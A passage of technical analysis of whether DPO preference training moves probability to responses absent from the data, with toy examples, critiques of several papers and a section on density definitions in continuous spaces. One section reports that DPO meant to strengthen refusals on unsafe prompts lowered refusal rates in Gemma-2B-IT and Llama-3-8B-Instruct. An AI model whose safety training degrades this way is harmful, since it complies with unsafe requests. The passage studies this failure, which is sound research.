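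If a fraction q of labellers prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest when 2βδ = log(q/(1 − q)). With β at 1 and two-thirds of labellers in favour, training stops at δ = 0.35, where the unseen share peaks. With 80% in favour, it stops at 0.69, where the unseen share is back at its starting value. With 95% in favour, the unseen share falls to 29%. If the labellers are unanimous, δ grows without limit and the unseen share tends to zero.

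Lowering β to 0.1 makes δ ten times as large. With 80% in favour, the policy then ends with only 0.2% of its probability on unseen responses, so in this case a weaker penalty reduces that probability.

The table shows only a small, temporary rise in the probability of unseen responses, but the rise can be much larger. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of one in a million and the rejected one 90%, while the unseen ones share the rest, just under 10%. If β is 0.1 and 80% of labellers prefer the chosen response, training ends with about 98% of the probability on unseen responses. The rejected response has lost nearly all its probability, and the chosen one has only 1%, though that is about 10,000 times its reference probability. This could happen when people write the chosen responses and the reference model would almost never produce them.

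It is less clear whether this outcome is bad. In a tabular policy, all the unseen responses gain by the same factor, so their relative proportions are the same as under π_ref. The trained policy responds roughly as the reference policy would if it could not give the rejected response. When it gives an unseen response, that response is no worse on average than before, so by that standard the outcome is not bad.

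If all the seen responses to a prompt start out equally probable, the unseen share can never rise above its starting value, however many pairs there are and however they are arranged. Each comparison changes two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so the changes across the seen responses add up to zero. The average of the exponentials of these changes is therefore at least one, which means the seen responses as a group cannot lose probability to the unseen ones.

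PPO does no better in this setting. Suppose the reward model has an independent score for each response, all starting at zero, and gradient descent fits these scores to labels that favour the chosen response 80% of the time. The chosen response ends with a score of 0.69, the rejected one with −0.69, and the unseen ones stay at zero. If PPO then maximises the penalised objective exactly, it produces the same policy as DPO for every value of β. Both methods in effect give an unseen response a reward halfway between those of the two compared responses.

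*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) obtains a similar pattern by changing the loss. The paper shows that the DPO loss, averaged over all of μ, splits into two terms. One rewards a policy for raising the probability of responses that labellers tend to prefer. The other is a regulariser that pulls the implied rewards of any two responses towards each other. The regulariser doesn't depend on the labels, so developers could apply it to unlabelled responses, but ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs.

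Guo and colleagues prove that if μ gives every response a positive probability, the regulariser covers all responses, and an optimum exists, then the ratio of learned probability to reference probability is the same value, C, for every unseen response. The ratio is higher than C for responses that labellers favour on balance and lower for those they disfavour. The full regulariser therefore prevents the model from concentrating probability on one arbitrary unseen response. Unseen responses can still gain probability as a group, since C may be greater than one. Computing the full regulariser over all possible texts is infeasible, so their practical method treats all unseen responses as a single combined response.

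### The claim that nothing changes

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the likelihood of a response outside the support of the data distribution. They conclude that DPO cannot promote good responses that are missing from the data. The table contradicts the theorem as stated, because the unseen share changes at almost every step.

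Their proof treats the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) as a function that can vary freely at each response. The loss doesn't depend on this function outside the support, so a gradient step doesn't change it there. They drop second-order terms in the step size, which is reasonable for a step size of about 10^(−5). But they also don't renormalize the probabilities to sum to one after the step, and that correction is first-order.

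A large step makes the gap easy to see. If we raise the log-probability of the chosen response in the table by 0.1, lower that of the rejected one by 0.1 and leave those of the unseen responses unchanged, the three shares become 0.221, 0.362 and 0.4, which add up to 0.983. Dividing by this total gives a proper distribution and raises the unseen share to 0.407.

The theorem also requires that the responses share no parameters and that the gains and losses of the seen responses cancel, which makes the sum in Ma and colleagues' update rule zero. With a single pair, they cancel only at the moment when the chosen and rejected responses are equally probable.

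A weaker statement holds throughout tabular training, and it is enough for most of what Pan and colleagues argue. The logits of unseen responses don't change, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change either. If tabular DPO makes a good unseen response more likely, it also makes every bad unseen response more likely by the same factor.

### When responses share parameters

When responses share parameters, training can favour particular unseen responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* analyses a case where the policy is a bag-of-words model. This model has one parameter per token and draws each token independently, so word order does not affect a response's probability.

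In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens, "very", "good" and "bad", and every response has exactly two tokens. Under a uniform reference policy, each of the nine possible responses has a probability of about 0.111. The only preference pair has "very good" chosen over "very bad". Training doesn't change the parameter of "very", because the token occurs once in both responses. It raises the parameter of "good" by τ and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount.

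| τ | "very good" (chosen) | "very bad" (rejected) | "good good" (unseen) | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| 0.69 | 0.163 | 0.041 | 0.327 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.751 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.903 | 0.052 |

Because "good good" uses the higher parameter twice, it soon becomes more probable than the chosen response, whose probability rises briefly and then falls. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves more generally that, when the chosen and rejected responses have equal length, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training. Probability moves towards responses that only repeat the token that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

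The two seen responses start out equally probable here, so the unseen share could not have risen in a tabular policy. Lowering β also raises the unseen share here, whereas in a tabular policy it reduces that share. If 80% of labellers prefer "very good", training stops at τ = 0.69 when β is 1 and at τ = 6.93 when β is 0.1. At τ = 6.93, the unseen response "good good" has 99.8% of the probability. With the same labels and β = 0.1, the tabular policy in the earlier example gave all its unseen responses together 0.2%.

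The example shows that results about tabular policies, including Ma and colleagues' Theorem 6 and the table above, don't carry over to models whose responses share parameters. It uses a bag-of-words model, though, and a real language model can learn that "good good" is a poor answer. The problem also isn't specific to DPO. A reward model that added up token scores would score "good good" above "very good", and training with PPO would then favour it.

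In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the policy and the reward model are both small neural networks that take one of eight prompts as input. The best response to each prompt is the one with the same number, and the data contain a random selection of pairs that leaves out some responses. DPO training raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some responses outside the data, but PPO assigned low probabilities to the ones that Xu and colleagues highlight.

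This doesn't test their theorem, although they present it as a practical check. The difference they proved between PPO and DPO depends on reference-excluded responses, and this response was not excluded, since it had an 11% chance under π_ref. Ma and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to it for the same reason.

The simulation shows that the probability of an unseen response can double in training. With a tabular policy, that probability could rise by a factor of 2.1 only if the responses whose logits fell held at least 52% of the reference probability between them, and some of them started out more probable than the responses that gained. Shared parameters could produce the same rise without meeting these conditions. The simulation doesn't separate the two causes, and it is a single constructed scenario, so it can't show how often either occurs.

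### Is the loss to blame?

Ma and colleagues' second theoretical result compares DPO with other losses. The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses differ in size, and the derivative for the rejected response is larger when the chosen response is already more probable. They call a loss balanced if the two derivatives cancel on average, and attribute several of DPO's weaknesses to its imbalance. According to their introduction, these weaknesses include a tendency to overestimate out-of-distribution responses.

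Their Theorem 7 points the other way. They compare how much each kind of loss changes the probability of an unseen response. For DPO, the relevant quantity is Σ v(y)π(y). For a balanced loss it is approximately Σ v(y)π(y)², and a larger value means a greater fall in the unseen response's probability. After rescaling the two to make them comparable, they prove that

Σ v(y)π(y)² < m Σ v(y)π(y),

where m is the average probability of a response. If so, DPO does more than a balanced loss to hold unseen responses down. Ma and colleagues infer that the trouble may not come from the loss at all, and that PPO's advantage may lie in the penalty that keeps it near π_ref.

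The theorem assumes that how often labellers prefer a response is statistically independent of the probability the model assigns to it. This would describe a model whose probabilities carry no information about what people like. But π_ref has usually already been trained to imitate good answers, and DPO training is meant to bring the model's probabilities still closer to people's preferences. In an earlier theorem, about how widely each method spreads its updates, Ma and colleagues assume instead that a response's probability and how often labellers prefer it rise together.

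If they rise together, the inequality can reverse. Suppose three seen responses have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and unseen responses share the remaining 0.90. Labellers prefer the first to the second, and the second to the third, 91% of the time, and the first to the third 99% of the time. If π_ref gives the three equal probabilities and the data contain every comparison equally often, the values of v are proportional to 0.375, −0.083 and −0.292. The left side of the inequality is then 0.00125 and the right side, with m averaged over the seen responses, is 0.00057. Here the balanced loss would hold unseen responses down more than DPO does.

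The example needs equal reference probabilities because Ma and colleagues take the model's predicted preference between two responses to be π(y₁)/(π(y₁) + π(y₂)), which leaves out π_ref. With β at 1, this matches the DPO loss only if π_ref gives both responses the same probability. At the start of training, when the policy equals π_ref, DPO's implied preference between any two responses is 50%, whatever their probabilities.

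The comparison also provides little evidence about PPO. Ma and colleagues classify the reward model's loss as balanced, but they put PPO's policy stage in a different category, in which the preferred response gets the larger push. So the theorem doesn't show that DPO avoids favouring out-of-distribution responses, or that PPO would do worse.

### The masked grid

The synthetic test by Ma and colleagues, which masks some prompt–response combinations, is a larger and less extreme version of the simulation by Xu and colleagues. It has 20 numbered prompts and 20 numbered responses. The best response is again the one whose number matches the prompt's, but the other responses now differ in quality. Labellers prefer the best response to a response one place away 65% of the time, to a response two places away 92% of the time, and to a response three places away more than 99% of the time.

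They measured the reward that each method achieved at three levels of masking:

| Share of combinations removed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.28 | 3.98 | 4.71 |
| Balanced-DPO, their main proposal | 4.45 | 4.40 | 4.68 |

DPO's reward was highest when the most combinations were missing. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that out-of-distribution responses may not harm performance, and suggest that the problem arises only in extreme settings where every response but the best is equally bad.

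The scores are weak evidence for that, because average reward doesn't measure how much probability a policy puts on masked responses. A policy could shift a lot of probability to them and still score well if they happened to be good. With 40% of combinations removed, we would expect about eight of the 20 prompts to lose their best response from the data, and a good policy should favour an unseen response for those prompts.

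It would also be strange if removing data really helped. All six methods in the experiment, DPO and five modified versions of it, scored higher with 40% of the data removed than with none. They may all have improved because of something they shared, such as the particular combinations that were missing or the reference model, which Ma and colleagues made by running ordinary DPO for 300 steps. They report one score for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so a difference of 0.4 could also be noise.

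A more direct test would measure the total probability on masked responses before and after training, separately for good and bad responses, across many random masks. Running the test with both a tabular policy and a network would show how much of any increase comes from probabilities having to sum to one and how much comes from shared parameters.

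## What language-model experiments have measured

The total probability of unseen long texts is close to one both before and after training, so researchers instead track the probability of the training pair, check particular unseen texts, or judge what the trained model writes.

### The training pair becomes less probable

*Rethinking DPO* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B (about half a billion parameters) on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The training used DPO for 100 epochs (passes over the data) with β at 0.1. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable, the rejected ones faster, and the logarithm of their combined probability gradually fell. The responses outside the pair, which the paper counts as OOD, therefore gained probability in total, though for long responses the gain may be tiny. The experiment doesn't measure which of them gained.

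The training was unusually intense. The researchers trained the models that they scored on benchmarks for at most three epochs, at a learning rate 50 to 100 times lower. With these settings, DPO raised the small model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 23.0 after supervised fine-tuning to 25.3. The falling curve comes from the intense run, so it can't show whether answers get better or worse as the pair's probability falls.

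The earlier prompt about the capital of Australia, where "Canberra" was chosen over "Sydney", shows why it could go with either. Suppose users prefer a full sentence.

| Response | Before training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| "Sydney" (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
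| Log of the pair's combined probability | −0.22 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Total probability of a correct answer | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Both policies have the same DPO loss, and the pair's combined probability falls by the same amount. Policy 1 moves that probability to a better wording of the right answer, while policy 2 moves it to a wrong answer. One has to look at which responses gained probability to tell the policies apart.

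A high probability on the training pair doesn't guarantee good responses either. *Rethinking DPO* also tests a variant that adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. After 100 epochs, this variant pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 100%, which left little probability for OOD responses as the paper defines them. But when the researchers asked the model to solve X² + 3 = 12, its answer began with "X = 12 / (12 + 3)" and continued with meaningless divisions. The variant's KL divergence from the reference model was 347, not far below DPO's 372.

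The paper's remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. If the mixture weights are equal, each prompt has one pair, and every training step lowers the loss, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. For a long response with a reference probability of 10^(−40), this guarantee still leaves almost all the probability unconstrained.

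### Most unrelated texts lose probability too

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland developed a more informative test. For each prompt, they score a fixed set of texts before and after training. The set includes rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, as well as texts unrelated to the prompt. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reuses this approach, and its unrelated texts include answers to other prompts, a sentence about a cat in a moonlit forest and a random shuffle of words. None of these appear in training as responses to the prompt being tested.

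Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. They trained for five epochs with β at 0.1. The table gives the average change in log-probability under DPO and under their modified method, Gate-DPO.

| Responses | DPO | Gate-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 | +1.17 |
| Rejected | −26.35 | −7.31 |
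| Unrelated | −27.55 | −1.42 |

A fall of 27.55 in log-probability means a typical unrelated text became almost a trillion times less probable. Under DPO, the log-probability of these unseen texts fell even more than that of the rejected responses. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the output that was already most likely under the model rose by 5.85, making that output about 350 times more probable.

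This is consistent with *Rethinking DPO*, because unseen responses can gain probability in total while nearly all of them lose it, if a few likely ones gain enough. But it shows that being absent from the data does not generally make a response more probable under DPO.

Ren and Sutherland call this concentration the squeezing effect. It arises from the way a gradient step lowers the probability of an unlikely token. The step lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the token's current probability, so the likeliest token gets the biggest increase. Here is one such step, of size 1, for a vocabulary of four tokens:

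| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.900 | +0.900 | 0.954 |
| Second | 0.090 | +0.090 | 0.042 |
| Third | 0.009 | +0.009 | 0.004 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.0002 |

The second and third tokens lose more than half their probability although nobody rejected them.

The tabular policies in the previous section don't behave this way when trained on one pair. In those policies, raising the chosen response lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, which exactly cancels the effect of lowering the rejected response. In a language model, these effects cancel only while the two responses share the same preceding words. Once their wording diverges, the updates apply to different next-token distributions.

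Gate-DPO tests this explanation by weakening the push on rejected responses that are already improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 1,

g = σ(50(s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At s = 0.2 the multiplier is 0.99, so training is nearly ordinary DPO, but at s = 0.05 it is only 0.08. With this change the fall in unrelated texts shrank from 27.55 to 1.42.

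Part of the reason could be that the model learned less, because the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 8.48 instead of 14.45. However, the gap grew by the same amount under IPO, a related method with a squared loss, and unrelated texts still fell by 7.82. So the choice of which rejected responses to push down seems to matter.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In another DPO run with the same model and training budget, reported in an appendix, the chosen responses fell by 4.84 instead of 11.90. The effect also varies between models. On Anthropic-HH, the chosen responses fell by 6.24 with Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback they rose by 1.13 with LLaMA-7B.

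Mouiche and Bahi regard a smaller fall in the probability of unrelated texts as healthier, which is debatable because a good chatbot should give shuffled words a very low probability. The rewordings of the chosen response would be more revealing, because they could show whether probability moved to better phrasings. But Mouiche and Bahi report only a single average for the preferred group, which hides any difference between the original and its rewordings.

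Mouiche and Bahi also had two language models judge which answers came closer to a reference answer. The judges favoured the gated versions 52% to 68.7% of the time. Each percentage comes from only 30 prompts, so 52% is about 16 wins to 14. Both DPO and Gate-DPO often produced repetitive text, which the researchers attribute to the small training budget. The DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times when asked to describe the sea.

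### Does the probability disperse?

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead argue that once a rejected response has become very improbable, DPO can no longer raise the probability of the chosen one. In their account, both responses then become less probable because they share many tokens, and the lost probability spreads randomly over unseen responses.

One demonstration uses a small network with four prompts and ten responses. Eight of the responses are in the preference data and start with a probability of 0.12 each, which leaves 0.02 for each of the two unseen responses. The probabilities of the chosen responses rise at first, but later in the 2,000 epochs they fall and those of the unseen responses rise.

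The network has only two unseen responses, so it can't show whether probability would spread across many unseen responses or concentrate on a few. The Pythia-410M results suggest that it concentrates. Yan and colleagues say that their toy model amplifies effects that are weaker and harder to see in real language models, where training usually lasts one epoch. The experiment shows that prolonged DPO training can raise the probability of unseen responses, but not how often this happens in practice.

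### "Yes", "No" and "Never"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked directly at which responses gained probability. They call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss but makes the chosen responses less probable on average. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

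In their simplest experiment, the prompt asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and each response is a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 such prompts and then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of responses. They trained OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to prefer "Yes" over "No" in some runs and "No" over "Never" in others. The table shows the tokens that had gained most since DPO began. An underscore stands for a leading space. Each figure is an average over the runs in which that token was among the three largest gainers.

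| Step | "Yes" chosen over "No" | "No" chosen over "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes +0.87, _Yes +0.04 | Yes +0.40, _yes +0.30, No +0.27, _Yes +0.18 |
| 25 | Yes +0.42, _Yes +0.41, _yes +0.08 | _no +0.90, _No +0.09 |
| 100 | _Yes +0.60, Yes +0.18, _yes +0.13 | _No +0.44, _no +0.40 |

In the "Yes" column, the chosen token loses most of its early gain in probability, but nearly all of the lost probability goes to the same word with a leading space or a lowercase first letter. If OOD means unseen, this is a large shift to OOD responses, although a reader would see the same answer. Razin and colleagues report the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, which here is from 0.96 to 0.27, but the token still ended 0.18 above its starting probability.

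In the "No" column, training first makes the opposite answer much more likely. By step 25 the probability has moved to "no" with a leading space, so the reversal is temporary in this model. It could still matter in practice because developers often stop preference training early.

In this second case, "Yes" is unseen. It is also unsupported, since the researchers fixed the pair in advance. But it is not reference-excluded, because the earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to answer "Yes" to some other prompts. When Razin and colleagues skipped that fine-tuning, OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and none of the responses that gained notable probability had the opposite meaning. With Gemma-2B, however, "Yes" still gained probability.

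They trace the reversal to the vectors that a network uses to score tokens. In a simplified model of training, the log-probability of another token z grows at a rate that depends on

⟨W_z, W_chosen − W_rejected⟩,

the inner product of z's vector with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common, including their negative meaning. The remaining difference may then point towards "Yes".

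For longer responses, they derive a score for the similarity of the two compared texts. Let H⁺ be the sum of the network's internal vectors over the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum over the rejected one. The score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

and higher values should mean more displacement. To test it, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the group's score, the more the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

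The same loss can raise or lower the probability of the chosen responses, depending on the preference pairs. This makes it hard to defend some critics' view that displacement is a fixed property of DPO.

### Refusals that turn into compliance

Razin and colleagues found a more serious case when they tried to make the chatbots Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most requests in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a separate model identified the refusals. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind.

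After one epoch of DPO with β = 0.1, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for the Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the Llama model. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

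This is the clearest evidence of harm in these experiments, but the harm didn't depend on unsupported responses. The models wrote the data themselves without a sampling cutoff, so μ equalled π_ref and every possible response was supported. The Llama model had also complied with about a quarter of the requests before training, so compliance wasn't rare. The harmful answers that gained probability were OOD at most in the sense that their exact texts were missing from the data.

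Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. The filtered dataset had only about 18 pairs, fewer than one training batch holds, so some of its advantage may come from less training.

### Data from another model

Some researchers call preference data "out-of-distribution" when it does not match the model being trained. *Investigating on RLHF Methodology* (2024), for example, uses the term for preference data that the trained model did not write. This is nearly the opposite of using it for responses absent from the dataset. Under the paper's usage, a textbook solution in the dataset is out-of-distribution for a model that would never have written it.

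Yan and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch with two language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on mathematics problems. In the best-matched condition, the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. In the other conditions, the researchers replaced the chosen response with the dataset's own solution, the rejected response with one from Qwen1.5-7B, or both. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks, averaged over two test sets.

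| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Same model | Same model | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset | Same model | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Same model | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B and 33B models both did best with their own responses. The 13B model did worst with the fully mismatched data, which left it below its starting point. The same kind of data improved the 33B model and ranked second among its sources. The sources also differ in quality and style, so we can't attribute the whole difference to mismatch.

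The refusal experiment gave the opposite result, with models becoming less safe after training on data they wrote themselves. When Razin and colleagues instead used refusals and non-refusals written by various other models, the chosen responses became more probable and refusal rates did not collapse. The researchers used a lower learning rate for those data, which may have helped.

The experiments likely disagree because the paired responses differed more in one than in the other. Yan and colleagues paired the best of eight solutions with the worst and dropped problems where all eight were similarly good or bad. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the models wrote both responses in a pair, and usually both were refusals. If this explanation is right, whether the two responses clearly differ may matter more than who wrote them.

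In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. The share of safe responses rose from 55.4% to 71.8% after they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses. They took this as evidence that DPO performs worse when the model and the data don't match. But fine-tuning on safe responses may also make a model safer directly, and a safety rate doesn't measure the probability of unseen responses. The experiment supports reducing the mismatch but doesn't show whether DPO favours unseen responses.

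### Unfamiliar test data

In other experiments, "out-of-distribution" describes the test rather than the training data. Yan and colleagues call SuperCLUE-Math an out-of-distribution test because they used none of its problems in training. Jian and Yang's *TPO*, from October 2026, uses the term for shifts in groups, prompts or preferences.

Reward-model tests can separate the effects of unfamiliar prompts from those of unfamiliar responses by changing one at a time, as LeVine and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. Yan and colleagues compared a reward model with DPO, using Baichuan2-33B and held-out pairs from Anthropic-HH. DPO's accuracy fluctuated more during training than the reward model's. Held-out pairs normally have both new prompts and new responses, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

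All these tests measure whether a model can pick the better of two given responses. A model that often picks wrongly may still rarely write the worse one, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that DPO moves probability to unseen responses.

### Claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Sense of OOD | Measurement | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO moves probability to OOD responses (*Rethinking DPO*) | Unseen: everything outside the pair | Log of the pair's combined probability, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Responses outside the pair gained in total, perhaps by a tiny amount; their quality is unknown |
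| DPO suppresses unrelated responses (Mouiche and Bahi) | Unseen texts unrelated to the prompt | Change in log-probability, Pythia-410M | Being unseen does not by itself make a response gain; the effect on chosen responses varies greatly between models |
| Lost probability disperses over unseen responses (Yan and colleagues) | Unseen | Probabilities in a toy network with ten responses | Unseen responses can gain in prolonged training; random dispersal remains unproven |
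| Probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning (Razin and colleagues) | Unseen, though not reference-excluded | Token probabilities, three models of up to 8 billion parameters | This can happen when the compared responses are similar; it was temporary in OLMo-1B |
| DPO can weaken refusals (Razin and colleagues) | Unseen at most; every response was supported | Refusal rates, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO can cause real harm without any unsupported responses |
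| Data from other sources weaken DPO (Yan and colleagues) | Not written by the model in training | Mathematics scores, Baichuan2-13B and 33B | The model's own responses worked best here; the harm from other data was clear only for the 13B model |
| A mismatch between model and data harms DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Mismatch between model and dataset | Safety rate, Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning on safe responses helped; the result does not show where probability went |
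| Unfamiliar responses are harder to judge than unfamiliar prompts (LeVine and colleagues) | Translated test data | Accuracy of one reward model | This held for that model and those translations; it says nothing about what DPO makes more probable |

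## Why the finite definitions fail in continuous spaces

Suppose a device chooses the loudness of an alert tone. Its response y is the tone's amplitude, which can be any positive number, and labellers compare pairs of tones. Images and robot movements are similar, except that each response consists of many numbers.

For such responses, a probability density replaces a list of probabilities. The probability that y falls in a short interval is roughly the density there times the interval's length. If the sampler picks amplitudes evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 throughout that range, and an amplitude between 0.50 and 0.51 has a probability of 0.01. A single amplitude has no length, so its probability is zero.

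### Every response has probability zero

If μ and π_ref both have densities, each amplitude has probability zero under both, so three of the four finite definitions apply to every response, including those in the dataset. Every response is unsupported, improbable at any threshold ε, and reference-excluded. The fourth definition, unseen, still separates the dataset from everything else, but the responses in a finite dataset have a total probability of zero. A new draw from μ is therefore unseen with probability one, and the missing mass stays at one however many pairs developers collect. The Good–Turing estimate is also one, because every response in the dataset occurs exactly once.

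Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the possible responses do form a finite set, but it is too large for this to help much. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 levels, which gives about 10^7398 possible images. As with long texts, nearly every draw would be unseen.

Replacing zero probability with zero density doesn't fix the definition, because the density at a single point is arbitrary. If we set the density to 0 at exactly 0.5 and leave it at 1 elsewhere, every interval keeps its probability, and no experiment could detect the change.

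### Support excludes too little

Topological support avoids this problem by counting a response as part of the support of μ if every interval around it, however short, has positive probability. In more than one dimension, balls replace intervals. The even sampler's support runs from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, so an amplitude of 1.2 lies outside it. For samplers with hard limits, lying outside the support is a reasonable definition of "unsupported".

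Many samplers can produce values anywhere in the space. A Gaussian, or normal, distribution gives every interval on the line a positive probability, so its support is the whole line. Even values more than 10 standard deviations above its mean are in its support, though it produces one with a probability of only about 10^(−23). If μ and π_ref are both Gaussian, no response is unsupported or reference-excluded in this sense, wherever the two are centred. The softmax has the same effect on text because it gives every token a positive probability.

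As in the finite case, we can't determine the support from data. If a Gaussian replaces the even sampler once in a billion draws, the support grows to the whole line, but a million draws would have a 99.9% chance of including none from the Gaussian.

### A density threshold depends on the coordinates

The density of a response depends on the variable used to describe it, which is a problem for the natural continuous version of "improbable", a density below some threshold. For example, a tone can be described by its amplitude y or its power z = y². A short interval around y is 2y times as long when measured in z but has the same probability, so if y has density 1, z has density 1/(2y).

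| Amplitude y | Density of y | Power z | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 5.00 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

With a threshold of 0.6, no tone with an amplitude between 0 and 1 is out-of-distribution when we measure amplitude. When we measure power, every tone with an amplitude above 0.833 is out-of-distribution, and these tones make up a sixth of what the sampler produces. The tones and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

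Fixing the share of draws that the threshold excludes doesn't solve the problem. Excluding the 5% of draws with the lowest density removes amplitudes above 0.95 if we measure density in z, but amplitudes below 0.05 if we measure it in (1 − y)².

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, propose that, given unlimited data, whether a point counts as an outlier should not change when we relabel the space with a continuous, invertible function. Density thresholds violate this principle. For any positive density on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, they construct new coordinates in which the density at each point equals its score. We can therefore make density rank the points in the order given by any such score by choosing suitable coordinates.

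Transforming the data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a Gaussian, as some methods do, doesn't help either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a further transformation can swap the densities of any two interior points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The paper's illustration uses coloured pixels, each consisting of three numbers. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. (The paper prints the white share as 1001^(−3), but the densities it reports match 1/1001.) The black pixels occupy 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A density threshold would pick out only the grey pixels, which look almost black, and miss the white ones.

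One could reply that the verdict should depend on the coordinates, because good coordinates contain real knowledge. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) makes this idea precise. The best possible score for telling two sources apart is the ratio of their densities. If the out-of-distribution source is uniform in the chosen coordinates, its density is constant, so ranking points by in-distribution density alone is optimal.

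In the example, a threshold on the density of z is the best test against a source that picks power uniformly. Such a source has density 2y in terms of amplitude, so it favours loud tones, which is why the threshold excludes them. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to guessing how the foreign responses will be distributed.

The guess can work in practice. Järve and colleagues fitted a density to the internal features of an image classifier. When the training data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an image from CIFAR-10 had a higher density than one from the related set CIFAR-100 about 87% of the time. When the training data was CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-100 image had the higher density 73% of the time. These scores are useful, but they apply to one set of features and one pair of datasets.

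### The densest point in 1,000 dimensions

Even when everyone agrees on the coordinates, a high-density response can be unlikely. Suppose a response consists of 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, where every number is 0. But the squared distance of a draw from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares, each with mean 1, so it is usually close to 1,000, and the distance is usually close to √1000, or about 31.6.

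About 95% of draws lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin, and the chance of a draw within 20 of the origin is below 10^(−68). But the density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at a typical draw. Density falls with distance from the origin, but there is much more volume farther out, and the two effects balance at a radius of about 31.6. A threshold that excludes low densities therefore cannot exclude the origin, although the sampler would almost never produce anything near it.

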